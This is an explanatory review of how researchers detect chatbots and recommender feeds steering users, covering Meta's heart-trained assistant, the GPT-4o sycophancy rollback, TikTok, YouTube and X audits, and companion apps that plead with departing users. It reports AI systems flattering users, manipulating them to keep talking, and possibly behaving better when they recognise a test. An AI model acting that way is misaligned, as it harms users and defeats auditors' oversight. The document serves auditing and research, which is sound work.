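Meta has trained a chatbot on real users' reactions and tested it on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI assistant, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

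They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would earn a heart, then gave its score different weights alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. Finally, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
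| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Han and colleagues calculated the margins of error as if every message came from a different person. One user may send many messages, so the true margins are wider. The 9.7 per cent rise only just reached statistical significance and might not remain significant after a correction, though the 28 per cent rise is more likely to.

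The trained versions were more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often give a heart as they sign off, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes several times in a row.

This experiment gives better evidence than a simulation can for two of the three claims that a detector of steering may have to support. The random assignment shows an effect on what people did, and the training selected replies because they were likely to have that effect. But the behaviour was only tapping on a heart, and much of the increase may have come from replies that people really did like better. The researchers did not measure whether users' views, decisions or tastes changed, whether users knew what the chatbot had learned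 to seek, or whether it treated vulnerable people differently. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

Meta's researchers noticed the problems because they also measured helpfulness and read the replies. If they had only counted hearts, they would have rated the version that kept saying goodbye as better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

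OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT but found it only after release. It updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

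The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. In what it describes as an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the new reward, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

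Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to test for sycophancy, and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases.

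The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new training rewarded. More participants would not have fixed this flaw. If a model learns to win approval by flattery, a test that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement. The expert testers' doubts were useful because they were based on a different kind of evidence.

The case is weaker evidence of steering towards a target. OpenAI did not publish any measurements of what users believed or did after talking to the model, so there is no measured effect to compare with a baseline. There is also no sign that the model favoured a particular product, opinion or action. The ratings rewarded approval, and the simplest way to get it was to agree with what each person already thought. Much of this behaviour was also visible, and OpenAI was monitoring users' feedback when it decided to withdraw the update. However,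 users could not see what the training had rewarded.

A model that agrees with everyone could still change people's views, but in different directions. Someone who suspects that a colleague is plotting against her may become more certain of it, while someone who trusts the same colleague may become more trusting. Their average opinion would stay the same, so a test for movement towards one option, like the game with the squares, would not detect the change. Researchers could detect it in a trial like OpenAI's by asking people for their views before and after several weeks of use, then checking whether users of the new version had moved further in the direction they already leaned than users of the old one.

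## How can a recommender system be checked for steering?

Suppose a man watches one far-right video a week in January and ten a week by June. YouTube's recommender may have drawn him towards them, or he may have picked up the interest from a colleague and searched for them himself. Either way, the recommender responds to each video by suggesting similar ones, and he may watch some because they are on the screen. His viewing history reflects both his interests and the recommender's suggestions, so it can't show which changed the other. A fixed-point audit of his choices would have the same problem.

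To separate the two, researchers have to change something and compare the results. They have four main methods.

| Method | What the researchers vary | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | The history they give to an automated account | What the system shows to different kinds of user |
| Replaying bots | Whether a bot copies a real user or follows recommendations | Whether recommendations lead further than the user's own choices |
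| Re-ranking by browser extension | The order of posts in volunteers' feeds | How that change affects people |
| Platform holdout | Whether users get a feature at all | How the feature affects people |

### Automated test accounts

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts to compare what TikTok recommended to supporters of each party before the election. TikTok's "For You" feed suits this method because the app picks each video and the user has little control over the choice.

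Every week for 27 weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues set up 21 new TikTok accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Nine accounts first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with the Democrats, nine watched up to 400 from channels aligned with the Republicans, and three started with no history. Each account then spent six days watching the videos TikTok recommended. The researchers compared Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week over equal numbers of recommended videos, and used three language models to classify the videos from their transcripts. Lost connections and TikTok's bot detection ruined many runs, so only 323 of the 567 could be used.

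*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own description of the project, reports that accounts with a Republican history received about 11.5 per cent more videos favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 per cent more material from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats. Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for Republican accounts.

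Because the researchers chose what the accounts watched at the start, users' tastes can't explain the difference, though the choice of starting videos might explain some of it. The Republican channels belonged mostly to independent creators, while the Democratic ones more often belonged to politicians in office. If people who watch independent creators also tend to enjoy other partisan creators, the feed could treat the two groups differently without responding to party.

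An automated account has no opinions to change, so the audit measures exposure, not influence. The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing content that favoured their side. This agrees with the audit, but these users had helped to shape their own feeds, so the difference may partly reflect their own choices rather than steering by the recommender.

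Audits of this kind also go out of date. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which reports another audit of TikTok, lists poor reproducibility and short-lived results among the weaknesses of current methods. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue their audit until after the January 2025 inauguration, but had to stop because TikTok strengthened its bot detection after 11 November.

### Replaying a real user's history

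Test accounts show what a system recommends, but not what a person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They picked 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with far-right viewing, from a panel of 87,988 Americans who let the market research company Nielsen record their desktop browsing.

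For each person's viewing history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. Another always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, a third took a random suggestion from the sidebar, and the last took a random one from the home page. If the bots that followed recommendations had ended up with more partisan videos than the person had watched, the recommender would have been steering viewers toward more partisan videos than they chose themselves.

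On average, bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person watched. The difference was small for centrists and grew with far-right viewing. In the sidebar comparisons, each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, on a scale where video scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. Twenty more such videos would therefore widen the gap by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

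In another experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then a centrist viewer. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, although a few still appeared on the home page after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that popular accounts of manipulative algorithms are overstated. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they ran the bots in early 2023, after YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the viewing of borderline content. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

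A deeper problem is that the real person made all those choices with YouTube's recommendations on the screen. If the recommender had given him a taste for far-right videos over the previous year, the bot that copied him would copy that taste too, and the comparison would count it as his own preference. The method can detect a recommender that is leading people further than their current preferences would take them, but it can miss changes the recommender has already made to those preferences.

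The bots also choose videos differently from people. Suppose one of 30 suggestions in the sidebar is extreme. A bot that picks at random will watch it about once in 30 tries, while someone drawn to such videos may pick it every time. The average suggestion can be moderate even if the list always includes the one video this person will click on.

Researchers can use the same approach to test the controls a platform offers its users. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes an audit of TikTok that copies a test account after one initial run, so that the copies can use different controls. Some users believe that TikTok's "Not Interested" button doesn't work. The paper points out that an audit might find that a control changes the feed, but less than users expect.

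### What people say they want

Another way to separate a system's influence from people's choices is to ask people about individual posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

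Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

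Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made of the ten tweets each person had rated most highly. It contained less anger and less partisan content, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. So a platform that followed people's stated wishes might reduce anger but also show them less from people they disagree with.

The algorithm also influences the chronological feed. People may follow an account because the algorithm once showed it to them, and writers may learn to post whatever it promotes. Both effects would make the chronological and algorithmic feeds more alike, so comparing them at one moment could understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

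### Re-ranking a live feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed it in a new order. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for undemocratic practices, and a post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

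The study ran during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with their normal feed, some participants spent a week with hostile posts moved far down their feeds. Others saw extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds the researchers did not alter.

| Change to the feed | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | 95% confidence interval |
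|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The changes went in the expected directions, but the intervals include effects close to zero. The results also don't explain why adding a few hostile posts seemed to matter as much as removing most of them. One possible reason is that the added posts came from outside the person's feed and so were new to them, while the other experiment only changed the order of posts.

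In questions answered through the extension while scrolling, people reported anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and 5 points higher when they saw more. A survey at the end found no significant difference in emotions. The researchers measured warmth the day after the study, so they don't know whether the change in warmth lasted.

Most participants (74.2 per cent) said they had noticed no impact on their experience of X. That suggests people can miss a change in their feed that affects their feelings. But the figure includes the control groups, whose feeds had not changed, so it doesn't show how many participants whose feeds did change failed to notice.

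This experiment shows how a feed can affect people, but it doesn't show what X's own algorithm was doing. It could still be used to test detectors on a live platform, because the researchers know exactly whose feeds they altered and in which direction. They could give the records to someone with a detector and check whether it identifies those people.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

A platform can test its own feature with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get it. Users don't have to install anything, and the company can include millions of them and log everything they do on the platform. Academics working with Meta ran an experiment of this kind on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, replacing some users' algorithmic feed with a chronological one. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026),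 the change altered the political content people saw and lowered their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that such an experiment could miss an effect that had already happened. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company. They randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

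Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations towards conservatism (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. Neither switch affected people's party allegiance or their hostility towards the other party.

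The null result came from the larger group (3,759 people, compared with 1,206), so a shortage of participants is not the obvious explanation. The two estimates differ by 0.11 standard deviations, and their published uncertainty implies a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

One explanation is that people who turn the algorithm off keep seeing posts from the accounts it led them to follow. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of people who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. The researchers also checked the chronological feeds of both groups, and conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched.

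People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence for some other reason. They were older and more educated on average, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such measured differences, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

An auditor should ask whether the holdout group never had the feature or had it taken away. If the feature has already changed people, they may stay changed after losing it, and the comparison will then show no effect. New users who never receive the feature are a better baseline.

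### How many people a test needs

Suppose half of a platform's users would choose a certain product without a feature, and the feature raises that share to 52 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.52. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, known as power. The bracket is 0.4996 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 9,800. Because the difference is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

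| Share choosing the product | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 90 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% to 50.4% | 245,000 |

A shift as large as the one in the squares game would be easy to find in a single choice. The last row is more like a chatbot that targets only a few vulnerable users. If a system moves 2 per cent of people by 20 percentage points and leaves everyone else alone, the average moves by only 0.4 points.

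Measuring the same people beforehand can reduce the sample sizes needed. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64 per cent of the variance, so about 3,500 people per group would be enough to detect the change from 50 to 52 per cent.

A test also needs more participants if some people don't stick to their assigned version. In the experiment on X, about 85 per cent said they had mostly kept to the feed they were given. If 15 per cent of each group used the other group's feed throughout, an effect of 2 points would measure as 1.4 points, and the test would need about 20,000 people per group.

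Slow effects are even harder to detect. If a recommender shifts choices by 0.1 points a week, the effect after four weeks is only 0.4 points, and detecting it requires 245,000 people per group. After 20 weeks, the effect is 2 points and 9,800 people per group would be enough. But over those months some people will leave, perhaps because they dislike what the feed has become, and the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The company may also change its algorithm during the test without telling outside researchers.

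Random assignment also works less well when users influence each other. Suppose a feed raises support for a policy by 4 points among its users, and their conversations and reposts raise support by 2 points among friends in the holdout group. The experiment will show a difference of 2 points, half the true effect. If writers change what they post to suit the algorithm, the holdout group's feed changes too, and the comparison doesn't measure that effect.

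One remedy is to assign whole communities to the same version, so that most friends share it. But people in a community resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. With communities of 100 people and a correlation of 0.02 between members' answers, the required number of people rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or almost three. Detecting the change from 50 to 52 per cent would then take about 29,000 people in each group, spread over some 290 communities.

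### Was the feed optimised for the effect?

Even a perfect experiment on users can't show why a feed affects them as it does. On X, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one. If conservative posts attracted more engagement in 2023, a feed built to maximise engagement would have promoted them without anyone intending to change users' politics. Users' feeds could have looked the same if an employee had deliberately boosted conservative accounts.

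The audit of TikTok has this limit too, and its researchers say they can't tell whether the partisan skew is deliberate or an unintended result of how the system works. They built 48 models to test whether likes, comments, shares and follower counts could explain the skew, and it was larger than any model predicted. However, Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok's algorithm also predicts how long each user will watch a video. If people who watch Democratic channels linger on attacks on Democrats, a feed that maximised viewing time would show them more attacks, and researchers could not see why from the public counts.

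An obvious way to check a recommender system for steering is to examine its training objective. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. This is direct evidence that Twitter was optimising for engagement, but not that anyone was optimising for anger or for a political opinion. Such a system will still promote anger if anger produces engagement.

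Ranking weights show how a platform trades one prediction off against another. Suppose a feed scores each post by adding the chance of a like to ten times the chance of a reply. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.20. A more contentious post, with chances of 4 and 3 per cent, scores 0.34 and ranks higher, although users are less likely to like it. A weight attached to a particular party, seller or product would be much stronger evidence of a target than these general weights.

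An auditor could learn why the company chose a weight of ten from its experiment logs, which record the versions it tested, what it measured and which version it kept. A note that the company kept a version because it moved users towards a product would show selection for that effect. If the company looked only at time spent, the auditor could survey users of each version and check whether the versions it kept also tended to be the ones that changed people most. That pattern would suggest that those versions increased time spent partly by changing users, even if nobody at the company knew it.

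Piccardi and colleagues' results give a small example of this kind of check. If hostile posts were a major source of engagement on X, moving nine-tenths of them out of sight should have reduced engagement, but the researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. They also found that political posts got more engagement than others, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This is some evidence against the idea that X's feed depended on hostility to hold people's attention, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

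### What researchers can get under the Digital Services Act

Outsiders rarely see a recommender system's objectives, weights or experiment logs. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that is not public, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU.

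Public data is of limited use for detecting steering because it doesn't show which user saw which post, or in what order. It can also be incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compares what test accounts saw on TikTok and Instagram with what researchers could retrieve through the platforms' research APIs, which let programs request data. The accounts collected posts between July 2024 and February 2025, and the researchers queried the APIs between March and June 2025. By then, some posts were unavailable because users had deleted them or made their accounts private, or the platform had removed them. An auditor who waits a few months therefore can't reconstruct the feed, and a missing post doesn't prove that a platform is withholding data.

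Platforms can also shut down an API that researchers depend on. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that many earlier audits relied on API functions that no longer exist. Test accounts and browser extensions don't need an API, and save each post as it appears on screen.

An investigator who suspects steering would learn more from non-public data than from public data, and the most useful records to request would be those of the platform's past experiments. They could include data on groups of users who never received a feature. Nobody outside the company can recreate such a group once every user has the feature.

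## Do test-bed results carry over to deployed assistants and companion chatbots?

Most experiments on steering by chatbots last less than an hour. A paid stranger talks to a model whose goal the researchers wrote, then makes a choice that costs her little. Someone who uses a real assistant may have talked to it every day for a year, asks about her own money or health, and doesn't know what its developers trained it to achieve. To predict what happens to her, a test has to match the product in five respects:

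- Users: a chatbot that harms only people in a crisis will look safe in a sample of healthy volunteers.
- Stakes: people give up a weak preference between two novels more easily than a plan for their savings.
- Length of contact: trust and habit can take weeks to build, and so can boredom.
- Objective: a model told to push a product may behave differently from one trained to bring users back.
- Means of influence: a product may remember earlier conversations, speak aloud, send notifications or decide which options appear.

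A laboratory test can overestimate or underestimate how much a deployed product steers people. Low stakes make people easier to steer, while a short test gives the system less time to steer them.

### One model, three subjects, three countries

The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues are direct evidence on transfer, because they used the same model and nearly the same procedure for policy, finance and health in three countries. Results in one subject did not predict results in the others well. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made little difference in policy but led more people to change sides in health, so an evaluator who tested only policy would have missed the effect in health.

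The model may have behaved differently in health. Participants there found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable, helpful and engaging than participants in the other topics did. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If they are right, loosening those safeguards could change the health result.

In policy and health, people in India were more likely than people in the other countries to commit to an action, such as signing a petition or paying for a trial of a supplement, although their existing views strengthened less often. A company that tests opinions in Britain could therefore misjudge what its Indian customers will do. But these figures include the people who only read cards, so each country needs its own baseline.

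None of the studies covered companionship, romance or mental health, and the model communicated only in text. The results therefore provide little evidence about voice companions that lonely people talk to every night.

### Why tests stay unrealistic

Researchers can't close all of these gaps, because some exist to protect participants. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to deliberately cause real harm in an experiment, so they used invented supplements and small bonuses, and treated a minor apparent loss as a sign of what might happen with more at stake. The effect may not carry over to larger sums, since a model that can persuade someone to give up £1 may be unable to persuade them to give up £10,000.

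One way around the problem is to remove a suspected influence instead of adding it. Researchers could not ethically make a chatbot discourage vulnerable users from leaving, but if a product already does this, the company can switch the behaviour off for a random group and see whether those users do better.

Participants may also guess an experiment's purpose and try to please the researchers or prove that they can't be fooled. Cover stories reduce this risk. In the finance studies, for instance, people believed they were trying out a new investment platform until they were told the truth at the end.

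Cover stories can leak, though. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied chatbots that try to stop people leaving. After one of their experiments, a participant posted a screenshot of the chatbot's plea on Reddit, and others compared theirs. The next experiment began nine days later with people from the same recruitment site, some of whom could have read the thread.

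The model may also behave better in a test than it does with customers if it picks up signs of the test, such as an invented charity or a user who writes like a script. This would matter less in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, where the model was following instructions to push a goal. It would matter a great deal in an audit for steering that nobody asked for, because the auditor would take good behaviour as evidence that the model doesn't steer users. An auditor can check whether the model recognises tests by mixing test conversations with real ones that users have agreed to share, and asking the model to sort them. If it can tell them apart, a clean test result deserves less trust.

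### When a user says goodbye

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or fictional character. Their makers have a commercial reason to keep people talking, since many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or in-app purchases. Users also often signal clearly that they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23.2 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 per cent of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellbeing app. Users were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations.

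To see how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six of them. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the replies, 200 from each app. They judged 59 per cent of replies manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai, 13.5 for Chai and zero for Flourish.

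The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31 per cent. The abstract also refers to "real farewells", although a language model wrote the user's side of every conversation. The apps' replies were genuine, but people who had used a companion app for months might have received different replies.

About a third of the replies coded as manipulative implied that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" A friend might say the same, and not everyone would call it manipulation. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described holding the user back by force. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, which shows that the categories are easy to apply but not that every reply in them is manipulative.

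De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms exploit farewells to prolong use. Their audit shows what the apps wrote, and companies have a business motive to prolong use, but this isn't enough to establish why an app gave a particular reply. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character may be clingy because its creator wrote it that way. A company could test this by running the same character on two versions of its model, one trained to lengthen conversations and one not.

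The researchers next tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. The software then prompted participants to send a farewell, and Jessie gave one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages (mean) | Further time (mean) |
|---|---|---|
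| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The abstract describes the increase as "up to 14×", but in absolute terms the most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

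Much of that time does not count as a success for Jessie. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75.4 per cent of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8 per cent they were being polite. Training a system to maximise messages would reinforce stronger attempts to keep users talking, even when the extra messages were protests or apologies for leaving.

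In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply made participants more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. The reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. That comparison can't show what happens after a year, when a plea to stay might work better because the user is attached or worse because the user has heard it before. The participants also had no reason of their own to leave when the software told them to, whereas a real user may have somewhere else to be.

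This steering is at most partly covert, because the user can read the plea and only its commercial purpose may be hidden. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. The "one more thing" reply did not make them more inclined to stop using the app (43 on a 100-point scale, against 46 for the neutral reply), while the claim to exist only for the user raised that figure to 70. A company that tracked only cancellations would therefore have no reason to remove the "one more thing" reply, even though it is the most effective tactic.

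### What happens over weeks

Longer use doesn't by itself show harm, since a student may spend hours with a chatbot because it explains calculus well, and a single short conversation can end in terrible advice. Harm also doesn't show that anyone or anything steered the user towards it. Several longer studies measure use and wellbeing, so their results need careful interpretation as evidence about steering.

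*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation. These assignments had no significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but because the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, loneliness may have caused the heavier use rather than resulted from it.

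A later trial varied the chatbot's personality more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, using a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. The term refers to steering the model, not the user.

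In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. Yet people who talked to warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who talked to cold versions.

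A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version were not significantly more or less interested in AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. So a one-session test would have overestimated the lasting appeal of a warm chatbot and missed the change in what people wanted from AI. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers who train models on ratings of single conversations face the same problem.

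That change fits the definition of an induced preference shift, since the researchers assigned the versions at random. It isn't evidence that any product was selected to cause the shift, because Kirk and colleagues set the warmth themselves, and moderately warm versions produced more attachment than the warmest one.

They also classified 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that these people wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. About 41 per cent of all participants liked it less and 68 per cent wanted it more, so 28 per cent would have shown both trends if the two had been unrelated. The difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test).

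Other results on companions are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, but users were not assigned to it, and almost two-thirds of the original group did not return. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes mixed findings, which seem to depend on the user, the chatbot's design and how people use it.

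*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a holdout study for a general assistant. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices. Because the comparison group also stopped for a day, both groups knew they were in a study of abstinence, which reduces the difference in what they might expect to feel.

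Two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03) compared with the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after participants could use AI again. The effect is small, and the estimate may be biased because more people dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent) than the two-week group (14 per cent).

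Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. This suggests a cause other than steering. A user who gets a recipe answer from an assistant has less reason to ring her mother, even if training never rewarded that outcome. A detector that treated every difference from a holdout as steering would raise a false alarm here. To test for steering, Zhao and colleagues' design would need to let both groups keep the assistant and remove the suspected feature or incentive for only one.

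### An audit of an assistant, step by step

Suppose an auditor suspects that a travel assistant favours hotels that pay it commission. Before seeing the data, she names a possible target, bookings at one particular chain, because a few of the hundreds of hotels will look favoured by chance. She also runs the same analysis on some chains that pay nothing, to learn how often her method raises a false alarm.

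Next, she collects matched conversations. She sends the same request hundreds of times, because the assistant's replies vary. For example, she might ask for a quiet double room near the station for under £120. She then changes one detail about the user at a time, such as the user's age or whether they sound rushed, in case the assistant steers only certain users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. Conversations can diverge after the first reply, so she also sets rules for what the user says next, such as always asking once whether there is anything cheaper.

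The third step is to vary the operator's incentive while keeping the user's request the same. Akbulut and colleagues told their model which outcome to pursue, but the auditor wants to know whether a commission alone is enough to make the assistant steer users. In one version, the operator's instructions include the fact that Alder pays commission. In another, a rival called Birch pays it, and in a third nobody does. If commission affects replies through a separate ranking program or through training, the company has to change it there. An outsider who can't make these changes may have to wait for a new partnership to begin and compare replies before and after, using unaffected chains as a check.

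She then compares what the assistant recommends and what it leaves out. Counting omissions requires a list of every hotel that met the request at that moment. Suppose 500 conversations in each version give these results:

| | No commission | Alder pays | Birch pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder recommended first | 35% | 46% | 31% |
| Cheapest suitable hotel left out | 12% | 38% | 37% |

Swapping the commission between the chains moves Alder's share by 15 points, with a standard error of about 3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hotel quality can't explain it either, because Alder's hotels are equally good in both versions. But the swap doesn't reveal that the cheapest hotel, which pays no commission, disappears. This happens about equally often whichever chain pays, so it shows up only in a comparison with the version without commission. An auditor should therefore include both comparisons.

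So far, she has measured only the assistant's replies. In the last step, the company gives a random group of real users the version without commission and compares what people book, what they pay and whether they are satisfied after the trip. If a third of users take the first recommendation and the rest ignore it, an 11-point rise in recommendations for Alder becomes a rise of less than 4 points in bookings, so this step needs far more people than the one before.

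Both groups should also say which chain, if any, they think the assistant favours. If most users of the commercial version know that Alder pays and book there anyway, the assistant has influenced them without hiding its target.

### Could the fixed-point method work on chat records?

George and colleagues fitted a model of a person and looked for steering in the preference at which the model settles. Their method needs a long series of similar choices, each followed by a reward or no reward. Chat records don't come in that form, so an auditor who has only old conversations would have to decide what counts as a choice and what counts as a reward.

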